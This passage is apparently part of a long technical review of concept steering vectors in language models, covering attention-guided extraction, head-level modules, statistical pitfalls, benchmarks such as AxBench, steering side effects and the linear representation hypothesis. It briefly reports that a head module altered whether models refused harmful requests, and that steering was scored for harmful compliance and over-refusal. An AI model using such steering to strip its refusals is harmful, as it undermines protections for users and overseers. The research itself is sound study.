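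On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, scores were highest from block 5 to block 20 and near zero in the first few and last few blocks. On Llama 3.3 70B, a smaller share of the blocks scored highly, mostly towards the front, though places and personas had two regions of high scores, from block 10 to 40 and from 65 to 75. In the Qwen models, the high scores were towards the back. Davarmanesh and colleagues find the contrast between small and large models striking, but measuring depth as a share of the network removes some of it. Blocks 5 to 20 of the small Llama's 32 lie between 16% and 63% of the way through, and blocks 10 to 40 of the large Llama's 80 lie between 13% and 50%. The later region in the large Llama and the Qwen results are harder to reconcile with the small model. Anyone mapping concepts would need to measure their locations afresh in each model, because the locations do not follow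 a common rule about depth.

A low score also doesn't mean that the concept is absent from a block. Each block adds to a token's activation, so information that a marker collects from the prefix at block 15 may still be there at block 30, when the marker has stopped attending to the prefix. A marker may also get this information indirectly, by attending to a statement whose activations already contain it. The scores are therefore better evidence of where a model collects information about the prefix than of where it holds the concept. This is an inference from how transformers work, and the paper doesn't test it, but it would help explain why steering all blocks worked best in the small model.

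### Matching concepts to attention heads

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, look for individual attention heads instead of whole blocks. Their method, Scalable Attention Module Discovery (SAMD), starts with an existing concept vector. For each head, SAMD computes the cosine similarity between this vector and what the head adds to a token's activation, then averages it over prompts that contain the concept. Su, Kempe and Ullrich call the K heads with the highest averages a module. SAMD needs only one pass through the model per prompt.

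The companion method, Scalar Attention Module Intervention (SAMI), multiplies the output of each head in the module by a number s and leaves the other heads unchanged. With s = 1 nothing changes, with s = 0 the module's heads contribute nothing, and with s = −1 their contributions change sign.

*From Concepts to Components*, which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, reports tests in language and image models. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with 208 attention heads, the researchers took entries for "dog", "yelling", "San Francisco" and the French language from a published sparse autoencoder. Five heads stood out for each concept. The heads for French were all in the later part of the network, which agrees with earlier evidence that such models work largely in English and translate near the end. The researchers repeated the search in the version of Gemma without chat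 training, and only one head changed, in the set for yelling.

The clearest quantitative result was for French, because a program can check the language of an answer. On 3,188 questions in French, the model answered in French 85.35% of the time. Setting s = −1 reduced that rate to 1.66%. Steering directly with the autoencoder's vector reduced it to 3.98% with the best coefficient found in a search.

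Other interventions were less precise. Reversing the San Francisco module led the model to list New York and London among cities in California, so the heads affected more than one city. Reversing the dog module led it to name the hummingbird as the best-known animal that barks. When the researchers multiplied modules by 10,000, the model repeated the concept over and over. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (Katzy et al., 2026) also uses attention patterns to choose where to intervene, and likewise reports that selective changes helped and excessive ones caused rapid collapse.

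Su, Kempe and Ullrich derived a vector for reasoning from 100 problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and amplified the five attention heads that best matched it. Accuracy rose from 84.61% to 85.44% on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and from 54.36% to 56.71% on an older 7-billion-parameter Gemma. This is weak evidence of a reasoning module, because the gain for Llama amounts to about eleven of the 1,319 test problems, the researchers chose the multiplier by trying several values, and the 100 problems came from the test set (without their answers). Results on common-sense and coding tests changed little. A separate ten-head module affected whether models refused harmful requests.

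The image experiment covered more concepts because it treated each label in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, as a concept. Reversing three heads could reduce a model's accuracy on the chosen label to zero while the model still recognised most other images, though its accuracy on labels for similar things may have fallen too. The heads for "tabby cat" were mostly in the final blocks. That location is less informative than it seems, because the researchers took each label's vector from the step that converts the final activation into a label. If the model represents cats differently in earlier blocks, heads near that step would match the vector best.

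Cosine similarity also doesn't measure how much a head contributes. With the sadness vector (0.6, 0.8) from earlier, a head that adds (0.3, 0.4) has a cosine of 1 but raises sadness by only 0.5. A head that adds (4, 0) raises it by 2.4, but SAMD would rank it lower because its cosine is only 0.6.

Su, Kempe and Ullrich don't claim that their modules are complete or that SAMD finds causes. Scaling the heads tests whether they influence an answer, but it doesn't show that each has a fixed role. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam and colleagues (2025) tested heads causally in Llama 3 models and found that a head's role depends on which others are active, and that several small sets of heads could each support the same task. A single list of five heads per concept would not show either finding.

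With a large inventory, many concepts have to share each head. If Gemma 2 2B had a million concepts and each used five of its 208 heads, the average head would belong to about 24,000 modules. Reversing that head for one concept would disturb thousands of others. This calculation goes beyond the experiments, but it suggests that lists of heads are too coarse to tell millions of concepts apart.

### Whether attention explains behaviour

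Attention-guided steering uses attention as a sign of what a token's activation contains. Since 2019, researchers have debated the related question of whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace, in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights in text classifiers agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the prediction changed when they removed it. They also found very different weights that produced nearly the same prediction.

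In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the comparison with other measures but disputed the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had changed a finished model's attention weights separately for each text, but in a real model, training shapes the attention weights together with everything that uses them. Finding another explanation for a prediction also doesn't make the original one false.

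In one test, they fixed the weights so that every word received the same attention. On a news-classification task, this lowered the F1 score only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention could explain little there. In another test, they gave weights from a trained model to a simpler one that read each word in isolation. For predicting diabetes from hospital records, the simpler model scored 0.753 with those weights, 0.404 with equal weights, and 0.503 with weights from a model trained to attend differently while making similar predictions. The learned weights evidently contained information about which words mattered. But for predicting a type of anaemia, the weights from the model trained to attend differently worked just as well. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites a later review that concluded that attention's value as an explanation depends heavily on the task.

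Wiegreffe and Pinter used small recurrent networks with one attention layer. A large transformer has many heads and many blocks, so a single attention weight is less directly connected to the final answer. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) describes a closer comparison, in which models received an instruction not to use a particular word. Attention to the instruction, measured at the point where the model either obeyed or failed, barely predicted which it did. The forbidden word in the instruction received 1.1% of the attention in failures and 1.2% in successes, and the words "do not" received 0.6% in both.

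One reason is that a weight determines only part of what a token receives. A head multiplies each weight by a vector computed from the other token, then adds the results. A weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.06, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 2 contributes one of length 0.4. *Order in the Court* (2021) notes that researchers have proposed taking these lengths into account. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes another improvement, which combines attention with its gradient. Serrano and Smith removed words from a text in order of importance to see how soon a classifier changed its decision, and found that this combination ranked the words better than attention alone. Either adjustment could produce new soft labels for concept extraction.

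Davarmanesh and colleagues use attention only to pick a useful marker and to sort prompts by how strongly the prefix affected them, so attention doesn't have to fully explain an answer. The gains on the 8-billion-parameter model are good evidence that attention works for both purposes, but the loss on Llama 3.1 70B shows that the sorting is not reliable for every model and data set.

### Attention sinks

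Softmax makes each token's attention shares sum to 1 even if nothing in the text is relevant. Transformers often place the surplus on a few uninformative tokens, which researchers call attention sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, cites a finding that the first token receives the most attention in 98% of heads in Llama and other widely used models. Punctuation and words with little meaning can also become sinks.

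The size of the sink varies within a model. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama 2 7B, attention to the first token starts low and jumps at around the second block. Sinks persist in sequences of random tokens, which shows that they don't depend on meaning. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, *Surgery* (2026) found a strong sink in one head of the last block and a weak one in a head of the first block.

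If a sink receives 90% of a token's attention at one block and 40% at another, the prefix can receive at most 10% at the first and 60% at the second. Raw attention to the prefix therefore does not reliably show which block matters more for a concept. It is safer to use attention for choosing a marker or labelling prompts, because each compares shares within one block. Even then, extra punctuation in a statement might draw attention away from the prefix and lower the prompt's soft label for reasons unrelated to the concept.

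### Problems with the permutation test

The permutation test avoids the largest attention sink by leaving out the first token. But it can fail heads that attend strongly to only one or two prefix tokens, a less obvious weakness that the paper doesn't discuss. Suppose the shuffle covers 40 tokens, eight of them in the prefix, and a head attends strongly to the prefix token "marriage" and weakly and evenly to everything else. A shuffle matches the real total whenever the large weight lands on any of the eight prefix positions. This happens 20% of the time, so the head fails however strongly it attends to "marriage". With two equally large weights on the prefix, 3.6% of shuffles match and the head still fails. With three, 0.6% match and it passes.

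The test thus favours heads that spread their attention over several words of the prefix. In "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage", every word except "marriage" could also appear in the prefix for another fear. A head could therefore pass by attending to the instruction to play a frightened person, without distinguishing one fear from another. This might also explain why different fears have similar profiles across the blocks. Researchers could check by changing only the word that names the fear and seeing which heads respond.

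Davarmanesh and colleagues also select a marker token because it attends strongly to the prefix, then use the same prompts to test whether that attention is high. If only chance were at work and the four markers behaved independently, at least one would pass for a given head and prompt 3.9% of the time, compared with 1% for a single marker. The actual bias is probably smaller, because the team picks one marker for the whole block instead of one for each head and prompt. They could remove the bias by selecting the marker on half of the prompts and testing it on the other half.

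The large number of tests is a separate problem. One concept in the 8-billion-parameter model involves 204,800 tests (200 prompts × 32 blocks × 32 heads per block). At a threshold of 0.01, about 2,000 would pass by chance even if the shuffles modeled chance perfectly.

A Bonferroni correction, the strictest common remedy, divides the acceptable overall error rate by the number of tests. For an error rate of 5% over the 6,400 tests in one block, each result would need a p-value below about 0.000008. With 500 shuffles, the smallest p-value above zero is 0.002. A p-value of zero only means that no shuffle matched, and the true probability could still be as high as about 0.006. The correction would need at least 128,000 shuffles per test for one block, or about 4 million per test for the whole model.

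A looser method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the share of false results among those that pass. With 500 shuffles and a limit of 5%, results could pass only if at least 4% of tests reached the smallest possible p-value. The method might therefore work in a block where many heads respond to the concept, but it would find nothing where only a few do.

The lack of correction for multiple tests does little harm to the ranking of blocks, which uses averages over thousands of tests. A score of 0.25 is 25 times what chance would give under the shuffling model. The lack of correction would matter much more to someone mapping individual heads, for example to record that one responds to fear of marriage. Mapping a million concepts in this small model with the same procedure would require about 205 billion tests, of which about 2 billion would pass by chance.

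## Testing whether a vector captures its concept

An extraction algorithm always returns a vector, even when that vector doesn't capture the concept, so someone has to check each one before adding it to a map. Davarmanesh and colleagues check by steering. They use the scoring rule from the *Science* paper, and the meaning of a pass depends on that rule.

### Five questions and the best of ten answers

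Each of the five classes of concepts has its own five questions. For example, the team asks the model what the scariest thing in the world is to test fears, and where it last felt completely at peace to test places. The team collects an answer to each question at every steering coefficient on a fixed list, and OpenAI's GPT-4o marks each answer 1 if it expresses the concept and 0 if it doesn't. A question passes if any of its answers gets a 1, and the concept's score is the share of its five questions that pass.

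For the 8-billion-parameter Llama with attention labels, the list has ten coefficients, from 0.55 to 1. The team generally chose each list so that the lowest coefficient changed the answer and the highest made it incomplete or incoherent. The lists for the two Qwen models run from 6 to 9.5 and from 15 to 21, so coefficients can't be compared directly across models.

Taking the best answer means choosing a coefficient separately for each question, after seeing the answers. A vector that needs 0.55 for one question and 0.95 for another gets the maximum score, although someone using it on a new question wouldn't know which to pick. The method is reasonable if the aim is to learn whether any coefficient works.

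The rule also makes weak vectors look stronger than they are. If a vector works on one answer in five, and the answers are independent, the best of ten passes 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% of the time. By the same calculation, the 94.8% success rate on this model could come from vectors that work on only about 26% of individual answers. The true figure is probably higher, because a vector that fails at 0.70 will often fail at 0.75 too, which makes ten related answers less likely to include a success than ten independent ones.

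The questions also make the test easier to pass. When the team steered the model towards fear of bathing and asked what it secretly hoped would never happen, it described an accident in a public shower. The question already calls for a fear, so the vector only has to make the answer about bathing. Making the fear appear in a recipe or a news summary would be harder. The paper's sample prompts also limit answers to 20 words, which is too short to show whether longer text would become incoherent.

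### Judge errors in a map of a million concepts

Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-4o wrongly passes 2% of answers that don't express the concept. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of ten such answers passes is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. With six coefficients, it is about 11%. Even a fairly accurate judge therefore becomes unreliable when it has ten chances to make this mistake.

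Suppose someone extracts vectors for a million named concepts, and 800,000 of them capture their concepts and 200,000 don't. A vector goes on the map if it passes at least three of its five questions. The table shows how many of the 200,000 bad vectors would end up on the map.

| Scoring | Chance that a bad vector gets in | False entries |
|---|---|---|
| One coefficient, fixed in advance | 0.008% | about 16 |
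| Best of ten coefficients | 4.6% | about 9,100 |
| Best of ten, with the same mistake on all five questions | 18.3% | about 36,600 |

The last row drops the assumption that mistakes on different questions are independent. A judge that counts any gloomy answer as fear of marriage may well be wrong on all five questions, in which case asking five is no safer than asking one.

If every good vector passes, 9,100 false entries make up only about 1% of the map. But that share depends heavily on the list of names. If only 100,000 of the million names had good vectors, the same test would pass about 41,000 bad ones, and 29% of the map would be false. A more speculative list therefore needs a stricter test. A second judge would help, but two language models trained on similar text are unlikely to make independent mistakes.

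### AxBench

*AxBench*, a Stanford-led study, chose the steering coefficient on one set of prompts and scored it on another. Its concepts came from published labels for sparse autoencoders trained on Google's Gemma 2 models. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and the Gemma model answered 72 other instructions in its usual way. Every method that needs labels was trained on these 144 examples.

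The main data set, Concept500, has 500 concepts for each of four blocks, two in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma and two in the 9-billion-parameter one. Concept16K covers all 16,000 concepts on the list. The team trained vectors on the larger set only with the methods that had done best on the smaller one, so the main comparison between methods uses 500 concepts per block.

In the detection test, a method has to tell texts that contain the concept from texts that don't. Some of the latter use a related word in another sense, as a text about savings banks would for the concept of a river bank. In the steering test, the model answers ten ordinary instructions per concept, which the team did not write to suit that concept. GPT-4o-mini gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept (C), how closely it relates to the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The overall score is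 the harmonic mean:

overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), or 0 if any of the three is 0

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall. One that repeats "marriage" for a whole paragraph might get 2 for the concept but would get 0 overall. The researchers tried 14 coefficients, chose the best on five of the instructions and reported the score on the other five, so a single lucky answer can't earn a vector a high score.

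The table gives averages over the four places. Detection is the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning, LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning, LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, entry chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
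| Sparse autoencoder, entry chosen on training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA trains small additions to the model's weights, and LoReFT trains small edits to its activations. ReFT-r1, the team's own method, trains one vector to detect the concept and to make the model write the desired responses. Fine-tuning all the weights scored 0.676, but that score covers only the smaller model and 20 concepts.

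Methods that detected a concept well did not always steer the model well. The linear probe, a classifier trained on the labelled examples, was nearly the best detector but the worst steering method in the table. Choosing autoencoder entries by how well they detected the concept greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. A map tested only on detection may therefore be of little use for controlling a model.

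Prompting's score also rose from about 0.71 on the smaller Gemma to 1.07 on the larger, while ReFT-r1's fell from 0.57 to 0.52. Prompting yields no vector, so it can't replace a map, but it is a useful comparison. If a prompt produces the concept and a vector doesn't, the model can express the concept, and the problem is in the vector or how it is applied.

Difference in means did far better on the 512 concepts, where it passed 74% of questions with attention-guided tokens. Davarmanesh and colleagues used different models and concepts, steered nearly every block instead of one, asked questions that invited the concept, and kept the best answer. The two results do not show how much each difference matters, but they show that a steering score means little unless the reader knows how it was measured.

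### Newer methods and better labels

Several methods have since matched or passed prompting on the *AxBench* score. *HYPERSTEER* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) used about 16,000 written descriptions to train a second network that turns a description into a steering vector. On the larger Gemma, its vectors scored 1.09 for descriptions seen in training, compared with 1.08 for prompting, and 0.93 for new descriptions, compared with 1.09 for prompting. This version of the network also takes the model's activations on the prompt as input, so it makes a new vector for each prompt. A map would contain one fixed vector per description, and the version that makes those scored 0.75 for seen descriptions and 0.63 for new ones.

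*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) reports a larger advantage over prompting. On six models with about 2 to 9 billion parameters, its method scored between 1.51 and 1.62, while prompting scored between 0.97 and 1.53. But the method trains adapters for the weights that compute attention, and uses the same set of adapters for every concept. It therefore helps with controlling models but not with mapping their concepts, because it produces no separate vector for sadness or Boston.

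Results for sparse autoencoders have partly recovered too. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that the automatic labels had caused the poor results. They matched dictionary entries to the tags that users put on posts in eleven Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball", and kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum. For several forums, these entries steered the larger Gemma about as well as LoRA had in the original comparison, though less well than prompting. A steering test evaluates a vector together with its label, so a vector can fail because its label is wrong. However, the improvement comes from the best matches, so it is weak evidence about the average entry in a large dictionary.

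Jørgensen and Hansen also found answers that matched the concept fully but received a concept score of 0. Judging errors can therefore keep good entries off a map as well as let bad ones on. *AxBench* had compared its judge with five people, who each rated 30 steered answers. The ratings correlated at 0.57 between people and 0.58 between the judge and people, where 1 would be perfect agreement. If people disagree this much about whether an answer is good, many answers have no clearly correct score to measure a judge's errors against.

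### What steering damages

A vector can produce its concept and still make the model worse in other ways. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the two Gemma models. It used the same kind of judge to score concept expression, and eleven other measures for side effects: fluency, relevance to the instruction, general knowledge, language understanding, simple mathematics, following precise formatting instructions, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones.

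The damage score is how far steering worsened each measure, as a fraction of that measure's full range, averaged over all eleven. A score of 0.10 means the model lost an average of ten percentage points per measure. Stronger steering generally increased both concept expression and damage. One of the strongest methods, A-PSR, raised concept expression by 1.20 points out of 2 on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with average damage of 0.11 and 0.12. A-PSR beat prompting on the *AxBench* score, but no steering method expressed the concept more than prompting did without also causing more damage.

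The average depends on how much weight each measure gets, so Yang and colleagues recalculated it with a million random sets of weights. The result held in more than 99.8% of them on both models. When they drew sets that put nearly all the weight on a few measures, the result held in 89% of them on the smaller model and 92% on the larger. Someone who cares about only one or two abilities might reasonably prefer a steering method.

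They also repeated the steering for 50 concepts with prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, although they had trained the methods in English. The table shows how the three judge scores changed on the smaller Gemma, with each method's coefficient fixed beforehand. Each score ranges from 0 to 2.

| Method | Concept gained, English | Relevance lost, English | Fluency lost, English | Concept gained, other languages | Relevance lost, other languages | Fluency lost, other languages |
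|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1.03 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 1.34 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

These vectors produced about as much of the concept in languages absent from their training data, which is encouraging for a map. But difference in means reduced relevance and fluency about twice as much outside English. A test that scored only whether the concept was present would not have detected any of this loss.

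As a side effect, weak steering with certain methods raised the smaller model's scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When Yang and colleagues reversed the direction, the gains disappeared or turned into losses, which suggests that not just any small disturbance would have helped. They conclude that the vectors interact with abilities outside their concepts, so a correct label such as "baseball" can describe only part of what its vector does.

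### Vectors that work on some prompts and not others

A vector can work well on average and still have the opposite effect on some prompts. If steering raises a sadness score by 2 points on seven prompts out of ten and lowers it by 1 point on the other three, the average is a gain of 1.1 points. The 512-concept benchmark can't detect these reversals either, because it gives a 0 both to answers that move away from the concept and to answers that don't change.

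Yang and colleagues cite earlier research that found that steering is sensitive to individual examples and to the conditions set by the prompt. The results of Sun and colleagues also suggest that the best steering vector depends on the prompt, since their prompt-specific vectors scored 1.09 on the larger Gemma, compared with 0.75 for their fixed vectors. This evidence is indirect because the prompt-specific version also has a more elaborate network.

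Steering too strongly can also make a working vector fail. In the earlier of the two blocks that *AxBench* steered, raising the coefficient first increased the concept score and then lowered it. To show how often a vector's effect reverses across hundreds of concepts, researchers would have to publish the change from the unsteered answer on each prompt, along with the averages.

### What a successful steer can show

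When a steered model produces text about its fear of marriage, one might conclude that the model can express this fear, that the vector caused it to do so, or that the model itself uses the vector when it processes the fear. Each conclusion needs more evidence than the one before.

To show that **the model can express the concept**, one clear steered answer is nearly enough, provided that the judge is right. That answer must be compared with the unsteered model's, because a model asked for the scariest thing in the world may name a common fear without steering. An ordinary prompt can often show the same thing with less effort.

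**The vector causes the expression.** To test this, researchers need to rule out that any vector of the same length would have had the same effect. They can steer with random vectors of equal length, or shuffle the labels before computing a difference in means, as Yang and colleagues did. Shuffling is the better control because the resulting vector still comes from real activations. The study's cross-lingual results leave out every method whose overall gain in English was below 0.1, including the shuffled control, PCA and both ways of choosing autoencoder entries.

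Comparing a vector with a random one doesn't test whether its name is precise enough. In one sample from Davarmanesh and colleagues, steering towards "behavioral economist" made the model speak as a cognitive psychologist. GPT-4o might catch that mistake, but neighbouring fears or moods can be harder to tell apart. A control with related concepts would test whether the vector for fear of snakes makes the model express that fear more often than fear of spiders. This needs no new answers within a class, because all its concepts share the same five questions and the judge can mark each existing answer for several concepts. For a million vectors with 50 answers each, checking ten neighbours would take 500 million more judgements.

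Researchers also need held-out prompts, with the coefficient fixed before they see the answers. The questions in the 512-concept benchmark differ from the statements that produced the vectors, but the coefficient is chosen using the same answers that are scored. *AxBench* meets both requirements for 500 concepts, but with only five scored instructions per concept. The main results for the 512 concepts compare ways of extracting vectors with one another. They do not include random vectors or a score for how often each vector produces neighbouring concepts.

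**The model itself uses the vector.** Adding a vector can't establish this on its own. A strong push may create activations that never occur with ordinary text, and later blocks may then produce text about marriage even if they never otherwise use that direction. The problem is worse with the best steering methods. ReFT-r1, for example, trains its vector to produce the desired text, so its success doesn't show that the model already relied on that direction. Jørgensen and Hansen write that successful steering would confirm the "ground truth" label of a dictionary entry. That is fair if the label describes the effect of adding the vector, but too strong if it describes what the model uses the vector for.

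The more direct test is to remove the direction while the model handles the concept in the usual way:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

With the activation (3, 1) and the sadness vector (0.6, 0.8) from earlier, h·v is 2.6 and removal gives (1.44, −1.08). The sadness component is now zero, and the Boston component is still 1.8. Researchers would then prompt the model to speak as a sad person. If it no longer could, but could still talk about Boston, that would be good evidence that it had been using the sadness direction. They would also need to try removing random directions, in case removing any direction has the same effect. If the model could still speak as a sad person, the result would be less clear, because it might use this direction when it is available and another when it isn't.

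Someone extracting named concepts already has most of what this test needs, since the prefixes that evoke the concepts can be put in front of new statements. But the scores for the 512 concepts and for Concept500 all come from adding vectors. Those scores can show that adding a vector is one way to produce a concept, but a map of what the model represents also needs evidence that the model itself produces the concept through that vector.

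## Whether one direction stands for one concept

A map with one vector per concept works only if each vector means the same thing at every strength and in every combination. If a vector makes a model write sad text at a coefficient of 0.5, a coefficient of 1 should make the text sadder, and adding the vector for Boston should produce sad text about Boston. Olah separated these two properties, that scaling a vector changes the concept's intensity and that adding vectors combines their concepts. They hold often enough to make steering useful, but recent experiments have produced vectors for which both fail.

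### Why straight directions often work

Linear detectors work well on many concepts, and they came close to RFM on the hallucination tests.

For steering, part of the explanation lies in the model's last step, which is itself linear. Jafari and colleagues derive the model's preference for one next token over another as

log p(y⁺) − log p(y⁻) = h·(e⁺ − e⁻)

where h is the final activation and e⁺ and e⁻ are the vectors that the model uses to score the two tokens. Suppose e⁺ − e⁻ is (0.6, 0.8) for "sad" against "happy". Adding half of this vector to h multiplies the odds of "sad" over "happy" by 1.65, whatever h was, and adding all of it multiplies them by 1.65², or 2.72. Scaling is exact here. But a concept affects many words, each pair of tokens has its own difference vector, and most steering takes place in earlier blocks. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee that a concept has one direction.

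There is also room for a great many directions. Garg and colleagues start from a classical result that m features, with at most k active at once, can be stored in a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k). For a million features with at most 100 active, k log(m/k) is about 920, so several thousand dimensions might suffice, depending on the omitted constant. But the result allows a nonlinear method to recover the features, so it doesn't show that a simple weighted sum could read them.

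There is less evidence that concepts can be combined by adding their vectors. Beaglehole and colleagues, who combined dishonesty with Shakespearean English, believed theirs was the only method that could steer open-ended text towards a mixture of concepts by adding vectors at every block. The two closest earlier studies, one on instructions about format, length and wording and the other on yes-or-no questions, had both reported that sums of vectors failed. Van der Weij and colleagues (2024) and Hong and colleagues (2026) also struggled to steer several concepts reliably at once, although both found techniques that helped.

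The choice of concepts may explain some of the disagreement. One answer can easily show both a style and a tendency to lie, because they affect different aspects of it. Two moods or two favourite cities are harder to combine because they affect the same words. The successful mixtures are therefore weak evidence about sums of similar concepts.

### One vector for four tasks

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) tried to break both properties in common language models. He used ordinary steering goals, such as negative sentiment. When asked for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop, for example, the steered model should write something that another language model judges to be negative. Hewitt had used positive sentiment in earlier work, but he switched because answers tend to be slightly positive without steering.

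He found his vectors by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a vector's numbers to improve a score. The score combined a likelihood, which is higher when the vector makes the desired example answers more probable, with a KL penalty. KL divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and a penalty on it is usually meant to keep a steered model close to the original.

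In the first experiment, Hewitt trained one direction v and four coefficients. Adding α₁v, α₂v, α₃v or α₄v steers the model for a different task in each case, and only for that task. If scaling a direction changed only the intensity of its concept, the four multiples would produce different amounts of the same concept.

In the second experiment, he trained two vectors that each steer the model well for their own task. Their sum steers the model for a third, unrelated task. If adding vectors combined their behaviours, the sum would produce both of the original ones.

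A transformer's feed-forward parts make such results possible, because they can respond to an input only within a certain range. In a simplified version, each unit outputs zero until its input passes a threshold. Three such units can be combined into

b(x) = max(0, x − 1) − 2 max(0, x − 2) + max(0, x − 3)

where x is the strength along v. The result is 0 up to x = 1, rises to 1 at x = 2, and is 0 again from x = 3. Four of these combinations, with peaks at 2, 5, 8 and 11, would give one direction four separate effects.

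Similar units can make addition fail. Let v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1), and suppose an activation (x, y) triggers three behaviours with these strengths:

| Behaviour | Strength | At v₁ | At v₂ | At v₁ + v₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | max(0, x − 2y) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | max(0, y − 2x) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | max(0, x + y − 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These formulas only illustrate how the effects could arise. Hewitt does not claim that his models use them.

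The experiments prove that such vectors exist, but not that they are common. Hewitt chose the four behaviours and used gradient descent, which could adjust every number in a vector, to produce them. He accepts that some directions may be truly linear, but objects to relying on linearity as a general rule in interpretability and safety work. Failures of scaling and addition are also the ones that Olah thought the field could not easily accommodate.

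They also show a gap in the tests of the 512 concepts, because the judge checked each answer only for the intended concept. A vector that produced fear of marriage at a coefficient of 0.6 and love of Boston at 0.9 could have passed every question.

### Whether the optimised vectors are natural

One objection is that Hewitt trained his vectors to behave strangely. A vector from difference in means or a sparse autoencoder comes from the model's own activations, so it may be a better guide to how the model represents concepts. Hewitt replies that he sees no reason to call those vectors more natural. He says that an average of activations in a space of thousands of dimensions is also an odd object, and that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better while preserving the quality of the text. He invites anyone who thinks the distinction matters to define naturalness formally and show that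 the definition excludes his examples.

*AxBench* supports Hewitt's claim about performance, since its best trained vectors steered much better than difference in means. But better steering doesn't make a vector more natural, because the vector may still rely on activations that ordinary text never produces. Hewitt's request for a definition of "natural" is stronger, because without one his critics can't show that their own vectors are natural.

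Different extraction methods also find different directions for the same concept. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla used four methods to build steering vectors for 950 concepts at five blocks of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, then broke the vectors into entries from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. In each of the 20 combinations of method and block, the entry for the intended concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. If both kinds of vector captured the model's natural units, they should have matched far more often. Some of the mismatch may come from mislabeled dictionary entries, so the result doesn't show which method is at fault.

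*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* may offer a starting point for a definition. It uses counterfactuals, pairs of texts or words that differ in one concept, to define linear representation separately for the words a model outputs and the sentences it takes as input. It proves that the first definition connects to linear detection and the second to steering. A test of naturalness could require a vector to match the change in activation when only the concept changes. Hewitt's four-task vector would probably fail this test, because one direction would have to match four unrelated changes.

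Even a vector that passed could change its meaning when applied more strongly, so the definition would also need to specify a range of strengths. Researchers could measure how far activations on ordinary text extend along v, then repeat Hewitt's experiment within those limits. If all four effects still appeared, they would be hard to dismiss as artefacts of extreme activations. If only one did, researchers could give the vector that single meaning on a map and record the range over which it holds.

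An easier test would use vectors that nobody trained for this purpose and apply the control with related concepts, described earlier, at each coefficient separately. If the answers moved from one fear to another as the coefficient rose, Hewitt's result would apply to a practical map. If this almost never happened, his examples would still be valid, but they would be rare.

### Magnitudes and circles learned in training

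Some networks learn nonlinear codes without being trained specifically to do so. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues trained gated recurrent networks, which read one token at a time, to repeat a sequence. The networks learned to distinguish positions in the sequence by the size of the numbers instead of by direction.

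In a simplified version with two tokens, let a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), and let the token in second place be scaled to a tenth of its size. The sequence "a, b" becomes (1, 0.1), and "b, a" becomes (0.1, 1). Dividing a by ten therefore marks it as second in the sequence, rather than as weaker. This code arose in ordinary training, so the objection about naturalness doesn't apply. It is less certain that large transformers do anything similar, because they work differently from recurrent networks and repeating a sequence is a narrow task.

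The evidence from days and months is easier to fit with a map. Engels and colleagues (2025) found that models can represent days of the week as points on a ring. On an ideal ring, with the days evenly spaced, Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97). Adding Monday to Wednesday gives (0.78, 0.97), which points in the same direction as Tuesday. Adding the two vectors to get a text about both Monday and Wednesday might therefore produce one about Tuesday.

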